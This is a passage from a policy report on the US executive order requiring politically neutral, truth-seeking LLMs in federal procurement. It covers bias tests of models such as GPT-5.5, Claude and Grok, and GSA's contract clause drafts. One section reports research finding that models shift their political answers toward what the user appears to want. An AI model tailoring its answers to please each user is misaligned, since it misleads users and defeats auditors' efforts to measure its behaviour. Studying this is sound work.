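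This is good evidence that people who disagree about policy can agree on what a fair answer looks like, although on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the two-sided answer than for one from their own side. Stray and colleagues also chose questions of value and left out purely factual ones. They expect raters to mark down misleading arguments, which would push models towards accuracy, but they have not tested this. Their standard could therefore help an agency apply the order's neutrality principle, but not yet its truth-seeking principle.

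*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that the order's criteria for bias and truthfulness are "inherently contestable", and that the order therefore turns federal contracts into a means of disciplining developers whose models serve progressive goals. But buyers often use criteria that people could dispute, such as quality or value for money. The danger is greater if officials define the criteria after seeing a model's answers, which the order does not prevent.

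### Intent and outcome

The order forbids only the intentional encoding of partisan judgments, but a model can also pick up a slant from its training text or its raters. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes an early comparison of models with opinion polls, which found that models refined with human feedback leaned more liberal. Phan and colleagues cite a later study of 18 models that found a preference for Joe Biden over Trump, which was stronger after tuning.

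Tests of a model's output cannot show which of these caused a slant. In the Post's 2026 test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matched Elon Musk's own. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* concluded from this that someone had probably intervened, which is a reasonable suspicion but one that Grok's answer alone cannot confirm.

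Documents such as system prompts and guidelines for raters are better evidence of a developer's intent than a model's answers are. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor who studies technology and polarization, told the Post that she would like companies to be clear about their value systems so that users know what they are using. But an agency can't tell from these documents whether the developer succeeded. Anthropic has published the character traits it trains its Claude models to have, including answering in a way that nobody could use to identify the model as conservative or liberal. Claude still gave one-sided left-leaning answers to 43% of the Post's questions. That would probably not count as intentional encoding under the order's wording, though a conservative user might reasonably object to it.

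Disclosure is therefore a workable way to judge intent, but it is a poor way to judge outcomes. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), which examines the order together with OMB's guidance, criticises the assumption that reading a prompt is enough and concludes that the framework does not make clear whether anyone must evaluate a model's performance, or how.

### How a paired-prompt test works

The most direct way to test for equal treatment is a paired-prompt test, which uses pairs of requests that differ only in their political side, such as one for an essay in favour of Republican healthcare policy and one for an essay in favour of the Democrats'. Choosing the pairs involves political judgment. Phan and colleagues pair socialism with capitalism and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and not everyone would accept these as equivalents. Pairs built on factual claims are riskier, because a model could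 pass by arguing equally well for a truth and a falsehood.

Next, the tester puts each request to the model in a separate conversation, preferably several times, since the answers vary. The tester must also choose a system prompt, because a model that behaves well with the instructions in a company's app may behave differently with an agency's instructions.

A grader then compares the two answers in each pair for depth, quality of evidence and willingness to help. The grader is usually another language model, which is cheaper and faster than a person. The score is usually the share of pairs that the grader rates as even-handed.

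A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of topics and grader. Suppose an agency tests a model on four topics with five pairs each, and the grader accepts all five pairs on taxes, all five on gun control, four on immigration and two on transgender athletes. The model scores 16 out of 20, or 80%. If the agency had used policing instead of taxes, and the model had passed only two of those pairs, it would have scored 13, or 65%. With a pass mark of 75%, the agency could therefore approve or reject the model through its choice of topics alone. If the agency kept the original topics but used a more lenient grader, which also accepted three of the four failed pairs, the same answers would score 95%. The score also doesn't show the direction of any bias, because four failures that all favour the left count the same as two in each direction.

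### The developers' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) reports a large test of this kind, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treated the top four as roughly equal. It cautioned that it had tested some models with their system prompts and others without, and that the questions mostly concerned American politics.

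A company that grades its rivals with its own model has a conflict of interest, though Anthropic did not rank itself first. It also checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's grading against GPT-5's. The two models agreed on 92% of individual even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The two models disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 was sometimes more lenient than Claude, accepting a pair of answers in which one merely acknowledged that the issue was complex.

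High agreement between graders also does not prove that they are right, because two models can share a slant. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used language models to grade encyclopedia articles, gave them an eight-part definition of neutrality and then repeated part of the exercise without it. About 86% of the grades stayed the same. The models may have relied mainly on their own standard of neutrality, or the definition may have already matched that standard. In either case, an agency could not count on a better definition to change a grader's standard much.

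OpenAI took a different approach. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the answers one at a time for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
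- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing without good reason

On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (severe bias), OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 at worst, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and strongly liberal questions produced more than strongly conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because most questions people ask ChatGPT are not about politics.

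Stray and colleagues complain that company tests are proprietary and opaque. The complaint applies more to OpenAI, which published simplified grading instructions, than to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions for anyone to reuse. Phan and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, ran Anthropic's test on newer models with a different grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 90%, but Grok 4.3 scored 53%, compared with Grok 4's earlier 96%. Grok may have become much less even-handed, or the change of grader and set-up may explain part of the drop.

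The researchers' own test measures tone and helpfulness separately, because a model can look balanced by hedging everything. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, and instead criticized particular laws and movements. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the models' tone became more consistent, but their helpfulness fell by about the same amount.

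### Independent measurements of slant

Independent researchers have mostly found that chatbots lean left. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025) reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw the slant, but Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second, although the company claims its output is unbiased. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant, and users trusted the neutral answers more.

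Hall suggested that the method gives policymakers a way to start evaluating bias. One advantage is that no researcher has to decide what the political centre is. But Hall acknowledged that what users see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that large surveys cost too much to run regularly. User ratings therefore seem workable for questions of value, where accuracy is less often at stake, but unsafe as the only standard.

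In June 2026, The Washington Post tested models with questions from that study. It asked each model for answers of no more than 30 words, and a reporter sorted them by hand into left-leaning, right-leaning or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The table shows the results reported by Schorr (2026) in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and adds the gap between left-only and right-only answers.

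| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 |

Schorr called Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced. The two had the same gap, but for different reasons. Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok usually took one side or the other, and its slants largely cancelled out. A user who asks Grok a single question is therefore likely to get a one-sided answer. Claude gave one-sided answers less often than Grok.

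The test used only a few dozen questions, so each answer moves a model's score by about three points. Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude usually has more room for context. OpenAI could not replicate the findings. The 30-word limit probably did make one-sided answers more likely, but Gemini almost always fitted both sides in. The Decoder objected that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a missing conservative argument is not always a fault.

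Models rank differently depending on the test. GPT-5.5 gave the most lopsided answers in the Post's test but scored 90% on Anthropic's paired prompts, while Grok 4.3 had one of the smallest gaps in the Post's test and the lowest score on Anthropic's. These results are compatible, because a model can help either side on request and still lean left when a user asks what should be done. The Post's approach seems closer to the order, which exempts judgments prompted by the user. But a vendor could argue that anyone who asks whether to abolish the death penalty has prompted a judgment.

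A model's answers also depend on who the user appears to be. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires, and all six leaned left. On 500 especially partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the researchers added a line identifying the asker as a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the line identified a progressive Democrat. When asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

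Törnberg and Schimmel show that a single score cannot describe the left lean, though they do not dismiss it as an illusion. The study's multiple-choice questions may themselves have signalled an academic test, so answers in ordinary conversations could differ. An agency would still do well to vary who the user appears to be when it tests a model. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) connects the order to a similar standard, that a model should give the same facts to people from different demographic groups. A model that changed the facts to please each user would fail that standard even if it encoded none of its developer's ideology.

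### Bias mitigation and accuracy

Civil rights groups object that the order could make models less accurate by discouraging bias mitigation, which is developers' efforts to stop models from treating people differently because of race, sex or religion. Some research supports their premise that untreated bias causes errors. Phan and colleagues cite one study in which models made racist decisions about speakers based on their dialect while disavowing racism. In another, models were quicker to label a hypothetical incident as terrorism if the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than if he was Christian or left-wing. Correcting that bias would give more accurate results to an agency that used such a model to screen reports.

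Phan and colleagues also found that mitigation need not make a model less useful. The answers of Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, initially implied a lower value for the lives of every non-white group than for those of white people. Training the model for political consistency on about 1,000 prompts brought these values much closer to equality and preserved its overall helpfulness, though helpfulness is not the same as factual accuracy.

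The best evidence on the other side is Gemini's historical images, where Google's attempt to correct one bias produced factual errors. Bias mitigation can evidently improve accuracy when it corrects a mistake and reduce it when it overrides a fact. The evidence so far is mostly indirect. A direct test of the civil rights groups' prediction would compare the same model's accuracy with and without mitigation.

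The order does not ban bias mitigation, and its preamble condemns discrimination by race or sex. But the preamble also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts a model should not incorporate. A developer worried about losing a contract might therefore cut back on testing for racial bias, even where it would have caught real errors.

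## How AI companies responded and how the contract terms changed

The companies that sell language models to the government said very little about the order when Trump signed it, but much more in 2026, when officials began turning its principles into contract terms.

### The first statements, July 2025

The Associated Press asked the main developers for comment the day after the signing. In its report, carried by The Star, only OpenAI addressed the order itself, saying it was waiting for more detailed guidance but believed its work to make ChatGPT objective already met the requirements. Microsoft declined to comment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and the data-analysis company Palantir did not immediately respond.

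xAI offered praise, but not for the order in particular. Its spokesperson Katie Miller, a former Trump official, pointed to a company comment that called Trump's AI announcements a "positive step". She did not reply to a follow-up question about how the order would affect Grok. Trump had signed three AI orders that day and released the AI Action Plan, which much of the industry welcomed because it promised to cut regulation. Applause for the whole package is poor evidence that a company liked this part of it.

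The companies may have kept quiet because they were giving in to the administration, or because they expected compliance to be easy. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, expected the order to have "massive influence" because technology companies were already giving in to the administration on other matters. Neil Chilson thought compliance would be easy, while Jim Secreto thought it would be "extremely difficult". OpenAI's answer was closer to Chilson's view, but a company that wants federal business is unlikely to say that its product doesn't comply.

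### The OMB memo

OMB's guidance of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), relies mainly on documents. An agency must obtain enough information from the vendor to judge whether a model complies with the two principles. Whenever it invites bids for an LLM, it must ask for four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product
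- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, such as when the public will talk to the model. The optional items include system prompts, content filters, the results of red-teaming and bias tests, and details of any training done abroad. A vendor may also have to disclose changes it made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include US states. OMB's example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics, much like the test Anthropic had published a month earlier. Under the memo, as under the order, agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

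OMB set no minimum score and let agencies weigh the principles according to how they use a model. In a footnote, OMB says truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. This answers part of Samir Jain's objection that limits on a model's speech should relate to what the agency uses it for.

The memo's version of the neutrality principle also omits the words "such as DEI", which follow "ideological dogmas" in the order. This has little legal effect, because OMB cannot amend an executive order and the original wording still binds agencies. But it gives officials who want to apply the rule evenly a less partisan text to work from.

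Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, before extending them at the latest. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. Unlike the order, which has no expiry date, the memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

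Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) told contractors that their disclosure requirements "just increased". Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, thought the requirements did not go far enough. In a Lawfare article, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), Hickok called the memo a good starting point but objected that vendors could fill in the cards with generic answers and grade their own models. Hickok also called the phrase "to the extent practicable" a "massive loophole", because most of the big developers already had federal contracts.

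The memo would require an agency to ask a vendor such as xAI for a system card, but it does not specify how much detail the card must contain. According to Hickok, xAI first released Grok 4 without a system card, and its later card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Hickok also complained that users' feedback goes to the vendor, which has an obvious conflict of interest. That criticism is fair for members of the public but overstated for civil servants, since agencies must set up their own reporting process for staff.

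### The March draft of the GSA clause

GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies order from, so its standard terms affect much of the government. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Most of the draft concerned government data. For example, it would have barred vendors from training their models on that data. It would also have barred them from using any foreign AI components. The order's two principles appeared near the end.

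The draft was stricter than the order in some ways. It applied the principles to AI systems in general, not only LLMs. It restored "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as the example of a dogma, three months after OMB had left it out. It also banned intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, and it omitted the order's exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. Under the March wording, a developer could have been in breach even if it had published its model's values.

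The draft required contractors to make only "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, and it didn't define the phrase. GSA reserved the right to test a system at any time with its own benchmarks and had no obligation to show them to the vendor, so a vendor that failed would have had no way to check whether the test was fair. GSA could suspend the system until the vendor fixed the problem. If an agency ended the contract because the vendor had not complied with the principles, the vendor owed "reasonable decommissioning costs", with no cap.

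Another term would have barred an AI system from refusing government requests based on its vendor's own policies. GSA published it within days of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic over a similar demand.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), from the law firm Jenner & Block, lists industry's main complaints about the draft as its scope, the ban on foreign components, the unlimited licence it gave the government, and GSA's informal way of making rules. It does not include the neutrality principle among them. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a contractors' association, asked GSA in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) to define and narrow the clause's scope. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause.

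### The June draft and the summer comments

GSA published a second draft on 17 June and, in the notice *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), asked for comments before deciding on "future action". In response to several of industry's complaints, it had limited the clause to LLMs that process government data, removed the unlimited licence, and allowed contractors to use some foreign components.

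GSA had, however, become stricter on the principles, which Pullin and colleagues called the one area where the new draft went further than the old. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, with no mention of commercial efforts. GSA removed the reference to DEI but kept the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments", as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It also listed ways a contractor might build in such judgments, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), system prompts and the documents a model uses when it answers.

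The June draft made punishment fairer. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a contractor would owe decommissioning costs only if it received written notice of a violation and failed to fix it. The government would have to explain the basis for its finding. The contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract, would cap the costs at a percentage of the contract's value. Vendors would not have to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets. GSA could still run unannounced tests, but it would have to disclose its benchmarks if it used the results against a contractor.

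The principles were among the six main topics at GSA's July listening session, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. GSA had received more than 75 written comments by the 3 August deadline. FedScoop's K. Sophie Will summarised them in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

Many companies objected that the clause held the wrong party responsible. Palantir, whose platform gives customers access to other companies' models, called it "irrational" to make a platform provider answer for everything a third party's model does. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to make a government-wide rule and that this one contradicted commercial practice and the administration's priorities. Nvidia objected that the publisher of a model anyone can download may have no dealings with the government and can't take on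 duties under a contract it never signed.

The contractors' association, now called the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, applied this reasoning to neutrality. It wrote that contractors can answer only for what they control and "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". This is a strong objection to the word "ensure". A reseller can write a system prompt, but it did not choose the training data and usually can't inspect it. The objection is weaker when a company such as OpenAI or Google sells its own model, although even a developer cannot guarantee every answer. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition also objected that the draft departed from normal commercial terms.

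ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) proposed narrower changes. ACT, a technology trade group, wanted GSA to disclose its benchmarks when it signs a contract, give vendors a set period to fix problems, and make clear that choosing training data in good faith does not violate the principles. The last request addresses developers' worry about the list of methods. They all have to select training data, and an official could describe almost any selection as ideological.

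The civil liberties groups CDT and EFF filed a joint letter with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and inequality. They also named the principles as one of their main concerns. Companies and civil liberties groups both wanted GSA to cut back the neutrality terms. The companies feared liability for something they could not control or measure, while CDT and EFF feared that officials would use vague terms to put political pressure on vendors.

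Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, thinks the government should test models for bias, and Hickok wants independent tests and more disclosure than OMB demanded. Some vendors would find such requirements as burdensome as the ones they opposed.

### The final clause

GSA announced the final text on 28 September 2026, according to Covington (2026), and it took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. Officials could add it to new contracts at once and to existing ones at their discretion. The table compares the three versions, using the March text, accounts of the June draft by Pullin and colleagues and by Crowell & Moring, and quotations from the final text in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

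| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Follow both principles, with DEI named as a dogma; no intentional encoding of partisan or ideological judgments | Follow both principles, with DEI no longer named; no building in of such judgments by a list of methods | Prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity; acknowledge uncertainty |
| Standard of effort | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" |
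| Government testing | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | At any time; benchmarks disclosed if used against the contractor | Automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Penalty | Suspension until fixed; uncapped decommissioning costs | Suspension until fixed; costs only after notice and failure to fix, with a cap set for each contract | Suspension at any time; costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

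GSA dropped the ban on partisan judgments and kept most of the truth-seeking principle in a milder form. It also removed the word "historical" from the order's phrase "historical accuracy", although historical errors had started the dispute. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty may still be absolute. The sentence that requires reasonable efforts towards accuracy then states that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty", and a strict official could decide that the reasonable-efforts qualifier doesn't apply to that part.

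The cap makes a large difference to cheap deals. If an agency ends a $2 million order for cause, the vendor owes at most $500,000 for taking the model out of service. On an order at xAI's price of $0.42 per agency, it would owe at most about ten cents. Where the new clause applies, vendors face almost no risk of a ruinous bill.

GSA gave up less of its own power. It can still test for ideological content, though the word "unsolicited" partly preserves the order's exception for judgments that a user asks for. But an automated test cannot show intent, so GSA could penalise a slant that nobody intended. GSA also widened its right to suspend a model. The June draft allowed suspension until the vendor fixed the problem, whereas the final clause allows it "at any time". An official who dislikes a model's political slant can therefore stop using it without showing that the vendor broke a promise.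 This is less alarming than it sounds, because most customers can stop using a product they dislike, but a vendor that depends on federal business would still feel pressure.

Some of the companies' other complaints also produced no change or only a partial one. The clause no longer covers AI tools that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The company that signs the contract is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. This falls well short of the withdrawal that Palantir wanted. Vendors must also report within seven days any material change that makes a model's outputs more biased or less truthful.

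It is hard to say whose comments influenced GSA on neutrality. An agency spokesperson told Will that the revised clause "reflects" its engagement with the public, but did not say which comments led to which changes. GSA had also made the neutrality duty stricter after hearing industry's complaints in the spring, so it evidently did not simply yield to objections.

### Reactions to the final text, and enforcement so far

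Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the principles (Will, 2026). She accepted that GSA's options were limited while the order remained in force, but thought the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

The clause still lets the government ask contractors for documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", even though GSA deleted the list that explained them. A contractor would have to look them up in the order or the OMB memo. The clause is now closer than either of GSA's drafts to OMB's approach, which also relies on documents.

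McSherry thought the government was moving in the right direction but called some of the remaining language "somewhat alarming". She could not tell what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and feared officials might use the phrase to refuse to work with companies whose content they had decided to call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at CDT, expected the shorter version to have "significantly fewer harmful effects". He warned that an official could still stretch "accuracy" and "objectivity" to coerce a vendor, but saw less opportunity for this than in the earlier drafts.

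The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but also several terms that could keep technology companies out of the federal market. Microsoft declined to comment, as it had in July 2025, and Palantir and Nvidia did not respond.

Regardless of GSA's clause, the order and the OMB memo still bind other agencies, including the military departments (except for their national security systems). An agency that orders a model through GSA may therefore need to add its own terms to satisfy the memo. GSA's clause may also change again, because formal rulemaking and another round of public comment are still to come, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

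Neither Hickok in March 2026 nor Will in October described any contract that an agency had refused or ended under the order. Michael Kratsios had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote that the administration had taken no such action over Grok and was expanding its use, including on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people. The public cannot see what tests agencies run or the results, so an official could pass over a model because of its politics without anyone outside noticing.

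GSA has also kept working with Anthropic, the developer that the order's supporters distrusted most. On 27 October 2026, eight days after the final clause took effect, FedScoop reported that GSA had expanded its OneGov agreement with the company, giving agencies 40% off usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026).
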